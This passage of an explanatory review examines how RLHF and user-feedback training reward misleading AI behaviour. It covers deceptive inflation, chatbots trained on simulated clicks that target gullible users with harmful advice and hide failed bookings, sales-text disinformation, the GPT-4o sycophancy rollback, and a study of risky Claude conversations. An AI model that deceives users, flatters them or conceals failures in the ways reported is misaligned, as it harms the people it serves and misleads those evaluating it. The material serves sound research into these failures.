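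An agent can also give up some real value to show off work it did well. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation is normally silent, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Suppose the first program is worth 1 point, the second adds 5 if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails, and the long log subtracts 1 point after a success. With a 50% chance of success, installing quietly is worth 3 points on average and installing with the log is worth 2.5. But an evaluator who thinks silence means success only 10% of the time values the quiet method at 0.75, so the agent does better in training by producing the log.

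Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the other two *overjustification*. "Deceptive" here means that the agent creates a false impression and is rewarded for it. The agent need not intend this or understand what the evaluator believes.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training selects a policy that is worse than the best available one, provided that each state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the evaluator. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

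$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

In the first example, hiding errors has $J = 3$, $E^+ = 1.5$ and $E^- = 0$, so $J + E^+ - E^- = 4.5$. A policy that is worse than the best one but looks better must have a larger $E^+ - E^-$, so it must lead the evaluator to overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification). The result assumes unlimited comparisons and also applies to DPO.

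An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. If the agent always attempts the second installation and hides every error, a log with no output from that installation proves that it failed. But a contractor who compares a few logs from a changing policy can't know that the agent behaves this way.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, when the evaluator's tests miss a bug, the evaluator sees the same passing results from the faulty program as from a correct one.

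### Giving evaluators the missing information

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed what evaluators knew and kept the task the same. Their chatbot advised shoppers and could see a table of product features that the shoppers couldn't. A language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked what the shopper needed, and up to 1 if it met the need at the lowest price. Buying nothing scored 0.

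When the simulated shoppers rated the chat as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. When the shoppers rated the chat only after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and the true score both rose. This comparison isolates the effect of missing information much better than the rerun by Chandna and colleagues does, because the model and the shopping task stayed the same. However, the feedback came from simulated people in a small, artificial shop.

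*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace test. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. The answers also contained more unverified claims, vague qualifications, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

If developers can't show evaluators more, they could try to work out what the evaluators thought they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the evaluator's approval as approval of holding the ball, not of hovering in front of it. The proposal is theoretical, and it needs a good model of each evaluator's beliefs.

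Even with a perfect model, a reward fitted to the evaluator's choices could still favour suppressing errors. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so those choices can't show how much the evaluator would value each kind of success separately.

### How large the effect is in ordinary training

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They think this is also true in practice when companies optimise for user feedback. Models trained this way have learned, for example, to lie about failed bookings. They doubt whether the same holds in practice for annotator feedback, because a developer can give annotators the source text, allow them more time and choose tasks they can judge.

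The reading experiment doesn't give a usable estimate of the effect in that kind of training, because its increase of about 24 percentage points in approval of wrong answers came from a model that mostly had to guess and a reward model that couldn't check its answers. The programming figure of 18 points is better evidence, because the reward resembled the tests people actually wrote. But it comes from ten evaluators, one small model and a reward that used only two tests per problem, when a developer who already has 34 would normally use more.

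A realistic version could also make each error more convincing while reducing the total harm. Suppose a model is right half the time and people approve 41% of its wrong answers, so 20.5% of all its answers are wrong but approved. If training raises accuracy to 72% and approval of wrong answers to 65%, that share falls to 18.2%.

No study has yet trained a model on full passages, using a reward model that can process them, and then given people three minutes to evaluate the outputs. This experiment would combine the two studies and show whether evaluators accept more of the remaining errors when the model also has a real chance of answering correctly.

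## Experiments on training with user feedback

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, but it may have a user's name, history and earlier conversations. A model trained on user feedback can therefore learn which answers please which kinds of people. Companies have reason to train on this feedback because it is free and they want satisfied customers. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in an update to GPT-4o.

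In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on user feedback and some users reward harmful answers. They simulated the users with language models because repeatedly deploying the chatbot to real people would have been expensive and, for some topics, possibly unethical.

### Repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

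The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method similar to DPO that doesn't need paired answers, and used the updated model in the next round.

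There were four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations:

- In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and wants approval.
- In bookings, the user asks for a ticket, a room or a table. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error message.
- In advice on risky acts, the user is unsure whether to do something such as gamble or skip medication. If the user goes ahead, the simulation makes it a good experience, which can raise later ratings.
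- In politics, users with different political views ask leading questions.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it sometimes gave poor advice on risky acts and often agreed with users' politics. The researchers first made all users "gameable", meaning they could give good ratings to harmful answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the rate of harmful replies reached 100%.

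In one example, a chef who had survived an overdose was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained model called a small dose of heroin "a great idea". It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter. When a booking failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the user might not want the booking after all. Harmful behaviour also rose in three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

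### Singling out 2% of users

In real therapy-like conversations, many people would probably prefer a difficult truth to approval of something they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of "gameable" users, who rewarded approval, and others, who rewarded answers that encouraged them to change. Each conversation began with a user profile, similar to a commercial assistant's memory, that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

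Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful replies and treated the rest appropriately. In a blog post with the same title, the researchers add that gameable users received harmful replies at about the same rate regardless of their share of the population. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris.

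One test used two almost identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the profile described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model offered to help him do so. When the profile described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his "dominance".

Singling people out in this way can increase the reward even when harmful replies would be unpopular overall. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. If 2% of users are gameable, giving that reply to everyone lowers the average rating by 3.84 points. But suppose 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others have a profile that mentions complete trust in the chatbot. A user with this profile is then gameable with probability

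$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.01} = 0.65$$

and the harmful reply raises that user's expected rating by about 1.2 points. If 5% of the other users had the same profile, the probability would be only 27%, and the harmful reply would lower the expected rating.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model could use other clues to tell which users were gameable, when half of them were. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target users by their favourite colour. When users had no profiles and their opening messages were identical, it could still use what they wrote later in the conversation, though less accurately. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

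### Why average ratings and standard tests miss it

In the example with 4-point changes, a model that targeted only gameable users would raise the average rating by 0.08 points, which a developer would see as a slight improvement. Reading random conversations might not reveal the problem either, because a small sample could easily miss the gameable users, just as it could miss the rare answer C in Gans's example.

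Standard tests also failed to detect the change. The ICLR version of Williams and colleagues (2025) reports scores on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and one toxicity test, with higher scores being worse. The first sycophancy test measures how a user's suggested answer changes the model's accuracy, and the second measures how a user's stated opinion of a piece of work changes the model's comments on it. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

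| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

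The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, probably because the test prompts contained no profile of a gullible user. In the comments on the blog post, a reader suggested adding such profiles to the tests. The reply was that this would probably reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity, but would still miss some harmful behaviour.

The model's written reasoning also did not reliably reveal manipulation. When the researchers asked the trained model to explain its motives before answering, it occasionally mentioned exploiting the user's weaknesses, but much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user.

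### Safety data and AI filters

The first remedy was to mix public safety data, including HH-RLHF, into every round of training. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but did little in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It also produced the best scores in the table on two of the three tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. The safety data had no profiles of gullible users, so the model could behave well on it and still treat those users badly.

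The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cutoff of 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version removed it reliably. The researchers describe two separate reasons for this in their post.

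In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. For example, replies with a harm score of 1.8 might get better ratings than replies with a score of 1.2. Both pass the cutoff, but training on them favours the more harmful replies, and the model can continue in that direction until its replies no longer pass. By the end of the therapy experiment, the filter was rejecting almost all conversations. The same filter would therefore have blocked most of the harmful replies if the developer had also used it on the finished chatbot.

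In bookings and advice on risky acts, the filter often failed to recognise the harm. The researchers had told it that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding an error was deception. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, but still let through attempts to talk the user out of booking. After a failed booking for a film festival, for example, the filtered model warned that subtitles could be tiring and suggested a shorter film or a trailer first. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user would discover on arriving at the festival. In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares removing manipulation this way to "whack a mole", because removing one kind leaves the incentive for others in place.

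### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, since its booking tools always fail and its risky acts always lead to good experiences. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how common it is. Targeting occurred when 2% of users were gameable, so they argue that it could also occur in practice if a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. They expect some users to do this for several reasons, including that people want validation and focus on short-term effects.

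This answers the objection that most people wouldn't reward such advice well, but it is less convincing on whether a real chatbot could identify the people who would. The profiles in the 2% experiment almost stated which users were gameable. In the tests with subtler clues, half the users were gameable, which makes guessing much safer. If only 2% were gameable and the model guessed as accurately as in the test with identical openings, about 93% of the people it picked out would not be gameable. Targeting would then usually lower its reward. Long conversations or a detailed memory might provide better clues, but this experiment doesn't show how much better.

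Williams and colleagues also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but the problems with its reading experiment make it weaker support than it seemed in 2024. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model can adapt to what it knows about each user.

### Competing for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in less contrived tasks. Two 8-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to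 predict the audience's comments.

The table compares each trained model with its original version on new items. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether the texts contained misleading product claims or disinformation, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of its judgements.

| Task | Model | Win rate over original | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
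| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One sales pitch mentioned a made-up silicone case, and one post gave a reported death toll of 78 as 80. Both models also used slightly more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often in social media posts.

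Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. For sales and elections, the abstract also combines gains and harms from different models or training methods.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Improvements learned from a simulated audience can therefore carry over to a real one. But misleading claims had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, so they can explain very little of this preference, which probably came mostly from better or livelier writing.

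### Asking for the rating later

In most of these experiments, raters judge a text before they experience its consequences. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shopping experiment is described in the previous section, delayed the rating until the shopper knew how the purchase had turned out. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

Each shopper needed one feature and could choose among three products, each with a price and eight features, or buy nothing. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper and simulated the result of each purchase. It then chose which of two shops' chatbots had given better service, and about 10,000 such choices served as training data.

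True utility is the score from the previous section, with −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The table gives average results for Llama 2, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the shopper chose | Satisfaction | True utility |
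|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something without the feature they needed, yet average satisfaction was close to the maximum. Training on later ratings led to lower satisfaction but much better purchases.

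Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
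| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more useful chatbot. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in usefulness. However, people evaluated only the finished chatbots, and a language model gave all the training feedback. The people also chose between prepared questions and spent no money of their own, so the size of the difference may not be the same in ordinary shopping.

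### Why waiting helps

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Suppose no product has the feature a shopper needs. An honest chatbot gets a rating of 3, while one that invents the feature gets a 5. When the shopper rates them again after the product arrives, the honest chatbot still gets a 3, but the other gets a 1. Training therefore rewards the lie unless it uses the later ratings, which favor the honest chatbot.

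In RLHS, a world model predicts the outcome of the user's action. If developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot can't raise a product's predicted quality by praising it. Imperfect predictions can still help. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant model to simulate outcomes, utility after PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. But if a simulator consistently overlooked a medicine's side effect, training would still reward advice to take the medicine.

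Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings a rational evaluator's choices closer to those based on the full consequences. If each step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then cutting off the view after $N$ steps can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

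With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 9 when $N = 0$, about 1.1 when $N = 20$, and 0.05 when $N = 50$. The formula covers only consequences after the cutoff and assumes that the evaluator correctly judges everything before it.

### When waiting cannot help

A later rating can't correct a harm that the user never discovers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on later ratings mentioned only a suitable model costing $950, although another cost $770. The shopper had no reason to complain because the dishwasher was suitable. In the main version of RLHS, shoppers learn only about the product they bought, so the chatbot may not be penalized for withholding information about the others. The researchers also tested a version that revealed all the products, but real customers rarely get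 that much information. Similarly, if a chatbot talks a user out of going to a film festival, the user never learns that the booking failed.

Some harms also appear only after feedback has been collected. The simulated transplant patient who skipped a dose reported feeling free and liberated, so a rating collected the next day would probably have been favourable. Waiting longer to collect ratings would capture more of the consequences, but it would delay training and make it harder to tell which conversation caused them.

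Waiting also fails when the conversation changes the person's standards for judging the outcome. If the restaurant owner comes to believe that his family deserves his anger, he may still approve of the advice a year later, even though the family is worse off. The theory behind RLHS avoids this problem by assuming that the user's preferences stay fixed, and the shopping experiment did so by giving each shopper a requirement in advance. Developers could record what people want before they receive advice and compare the outcome with that record. But this would also penalise a chatbot that gave someone a good reason to change their mind.

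## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated clicks. OpenAI used real people's clicks in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update reached users in late April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI itself, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

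### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

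In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the post-mortem, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

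OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it. Neither statement gives the weights on the rewards or compares models trained with and without the clicks, so the clicks may have caused most of the change or only part of it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. It is also unclear whether the company had trained on clicks before, because the first statement presents them as a normal part of shaping the model, while the post-mortem calls this reward an addition.

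If OpenAI is right about the cause, the incident combined overriding with sycophancy, because the model followed users' approval where it conflicted with a more reliable reward, and users approved of being agreed with. The weight on the primary reward need not have changed, just as the weight on accuracy didn't in the earlier essay example. The new model also went against the company's written rules, since the Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

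OpenAI's primary reward may also have contributed to the sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If the primary reward sometimes favoured agreement, as the public reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues did, removing the clicks would have solved only part of the problem.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

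Although a few experts were uneasy, the company launched because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later said that launching had been the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence that the update was good for users. OpenAI judges such tests by clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model to earn clicks, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well. The expert testers' doubts were more independent evidence than approval from more users would have been, because the testers were judging the model against the company's principles.

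However, the testers' doubts were vague, and a company that delayed every update because someone disliked its tone would release very little. To judge how bad the decision was at the time, outsiders would need to know how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The post-mortem doesn't include this.

### Promises and evidence that OpenAI kept them

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but said it would now explain even small updates and their known limitations.

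In its first statement, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using clicks as a reward. Like the delayed ratings in the shopping experiment, this change could correct only the harms that users discover.

There is evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand has a page titled *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, which lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering. Lower scores mean less sycophancy, so the two GPT-5 models improved on GPT-4o by 64% and 72%.

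These scores show that a test exists and that later models did better on it, but not whether a bad score would stop a launch or whether uneasy testers now have more influence. The best evidence for outsiders would be a case in which OpenAI held back a popular model because of its behaviour.

### Measuring risk in 1.5 million Claude conversations

The GPT-4o incident became public because the behaviour was conspicuous and affected many users at once. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for rarer problems in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who had also led the earlier study of preference data. The researchers later presented the paper as a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

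The study is about what Sharma and colleagues call *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone in a difficult relationship might ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative. If the chatbot simply agrees, it may distort their beliefs. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may replace a value they hold. If it writes an angry message and they send it, they may have acted in a way they otherwise wouldn't.

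A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such distortion. For beliefs, they rated a chatbot failing to correct a mistaken statistic as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. For actions, they rated a user asking "should I send this now?" as mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life as severe.

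A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest. No researcher read users' conversations without permission. The table gives approximate rates, partly from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user announcing a new false belief or regretting a message.

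| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But Sharma and colleagues point out that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

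The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of use.

About a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. For actions, the figure was about one in fifty. The method probably explains part of this difference, since people reveal their beliefs as they talk but usually act after they leave the chat. The researchers consider their counts of actual distortion a likely lower bound.

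The grading is also approximate. More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The initial filter also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. The rates are therefore rough estimates.

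### How sycophancy appears in the conversations

Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude put users' beliefs at risk, while outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then added to the story and asked again. Most conversations that put beliefs at risk escalated this way.

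The most common subject of these distortions was more ordinary: other people's thoughts and motives. Claude would tell a user what a partner or colleague was really thinking, based on only one side of the story. This is harder to grade than an arithmetic mistake, because neither the model nor the grader has access to what the other person was thinking.

In the riskiest conversations about actions, Claude often wrote complete scripts. Some users asked for dozens of romantic messages in a row, and Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. These users usually accepted the scripts they had asked for. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because users also choose to hand over decisions.

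The definition can be disputed here. Someone who asks for help with a breakup message may just want a better message, as people do when they ask friends what to write. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that users' approval could reflect a robust desire to defer. A chatbot confirming a user's belief that strangers are following them is much clearer evidence of a failure than a chatbot writing many text messages for a user.

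### Ratings before and after regret

Claude users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the whole conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share in the whole sample.

| What was distorted | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it happened |
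|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | above average | well below average |
| Actions | above average | well below average |

Users therefore liked the risky conversations more than the average one, and this held across topics. This fits the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, in which users favoured answers that agreed with their invalid moral claims.

Approval fell sharply when users had apparently acted on the advice and regretted it. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". But users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. Some ended relationships, lost money or prepared public announcements, yet most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

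Later ratings were also more informative in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. In the chatbot data, however, part of the difference in ratings between distorted actions and distorted beliefs comes from how the graders identified them. They often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. They identified distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied people.

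The low ratings also come only from people who returned to the conversation and showed what had happened. A user who gave a draft a thumbs-up in the evening, sent it, and regretted it the next morning may never have come back. The record would then contain only the thumbs-up, and training on it would reward the draft.

### Who rates, and what else changed

These records come from people with real problems, at a scale no laboratory study could match. Sharma and colleagues could find behaviour that occurs once in several thousand conversations, which a trial with a few hundred participants would probably miss. They also didn't have to guess how many users reward harmful answers, whereas Williams and colleagues had to for their simulation.

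But the ratings can't show that people clicked thumbs-up because of the distortion. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Many of the riskiest conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. People who disliked Claude's answers would probably have left much earlier, so long conversations may get high ratings whatever they contain.

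People who rate conversations are also unlikely to be typical users. Anthropic notes that they tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. This matters when interpreting a second finding, that conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common in the rated sample over the year, rising sharply around June 2025.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.25% even though the risky conversations have not changed.

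Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so a new model is unlikely to be the only cause. Risky conversations also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the rise. Anthropic says sycophancy declined from one generation of models to the next over the same period. Both trends can be real if people bring more personal questions to a less sycophantic model.

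OpenAI's A/B test had almost the opposite limitation. In such a test, a company normally assigns users to the old or new model at random, so a difference in ratings can show what the update caused, but not whether it was good for people. A company could combine the two methods by also counting signs of false beliefs and regret in both groups, though the count would still miss people who never came back to the conversation.

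### A test of the preference model

High ratings affect a model's behaviour only if training rewards what users liked. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could be disempowering, for example because the user asked what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. For each one, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and another Claude model marked which were disempowering. The researchers used best-of-N sampling to see which replies the preference model selected.

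The share of disempowering replies changed little as N increased. By the best-of-N theorem in the section on sycophancy, this means the preference model's ranking had little overall connection with the behaviour. The model may still have ranked disempowering replies higher on some prompts and lower on others, since these differences could cancel out in the average.

The preference model could have done much better. If half the replies to a prompt were disempowering, a selector that chose from four replies and avoided disempowering ones whenever possible would fail only when all four were disempowering, about 6% of the time. The researchers compared the preference model with such a selector and with one that always chose disempowering replies.

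The result is more reassuring than the raw ratings, because this preference model didn't clearly favour the replies that users seem to reward with their clicks. But optimising further against it wouldn't fix the problem. The grader was also noisy, sometimes marking two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The prompts were artificial and chosen to cause trouble, so the test gives little evidence of how often such replies occur in normal use.

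### Sycophancy tests before release in 2026

Companies now publish some of their sycophancy results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Measuring both makes sense because a model can avoid flattering people by criticising everything, which doesn't help a user with a sound business plan.

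*R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of company claims on a personal website, cites Anthropic's report that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. The test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model plays the user and another grades the conversation. These figures are relative, so we can't tell from them how much sycophancy is left. An 85% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 3% or from 2% to 0.3%.

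About 60% of the conversations in the Claude study used Sonnet 4.5, one of these improved models. Severe risks to users' beliefs still occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Models can therefore improve greatly on a sycophancy test while many serious cases remain among real users.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model's results on mental health as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Good results there are relevant to the worst cases in the Claude study, but they don't measure everyday flattery.

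OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has sections on mental-health conversations with simulated users, factual errors in cases that users had flagged, and deceptive interactions with users. None of the headings in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy. The company may test for it under another heading or without publishing the result, but outsiders can't identify an obvious figure from the headings to compare with the GPT-5 scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle that stopped its work. This tests whether a model is honest about its own work, and a model could pass while praising a bad idea.

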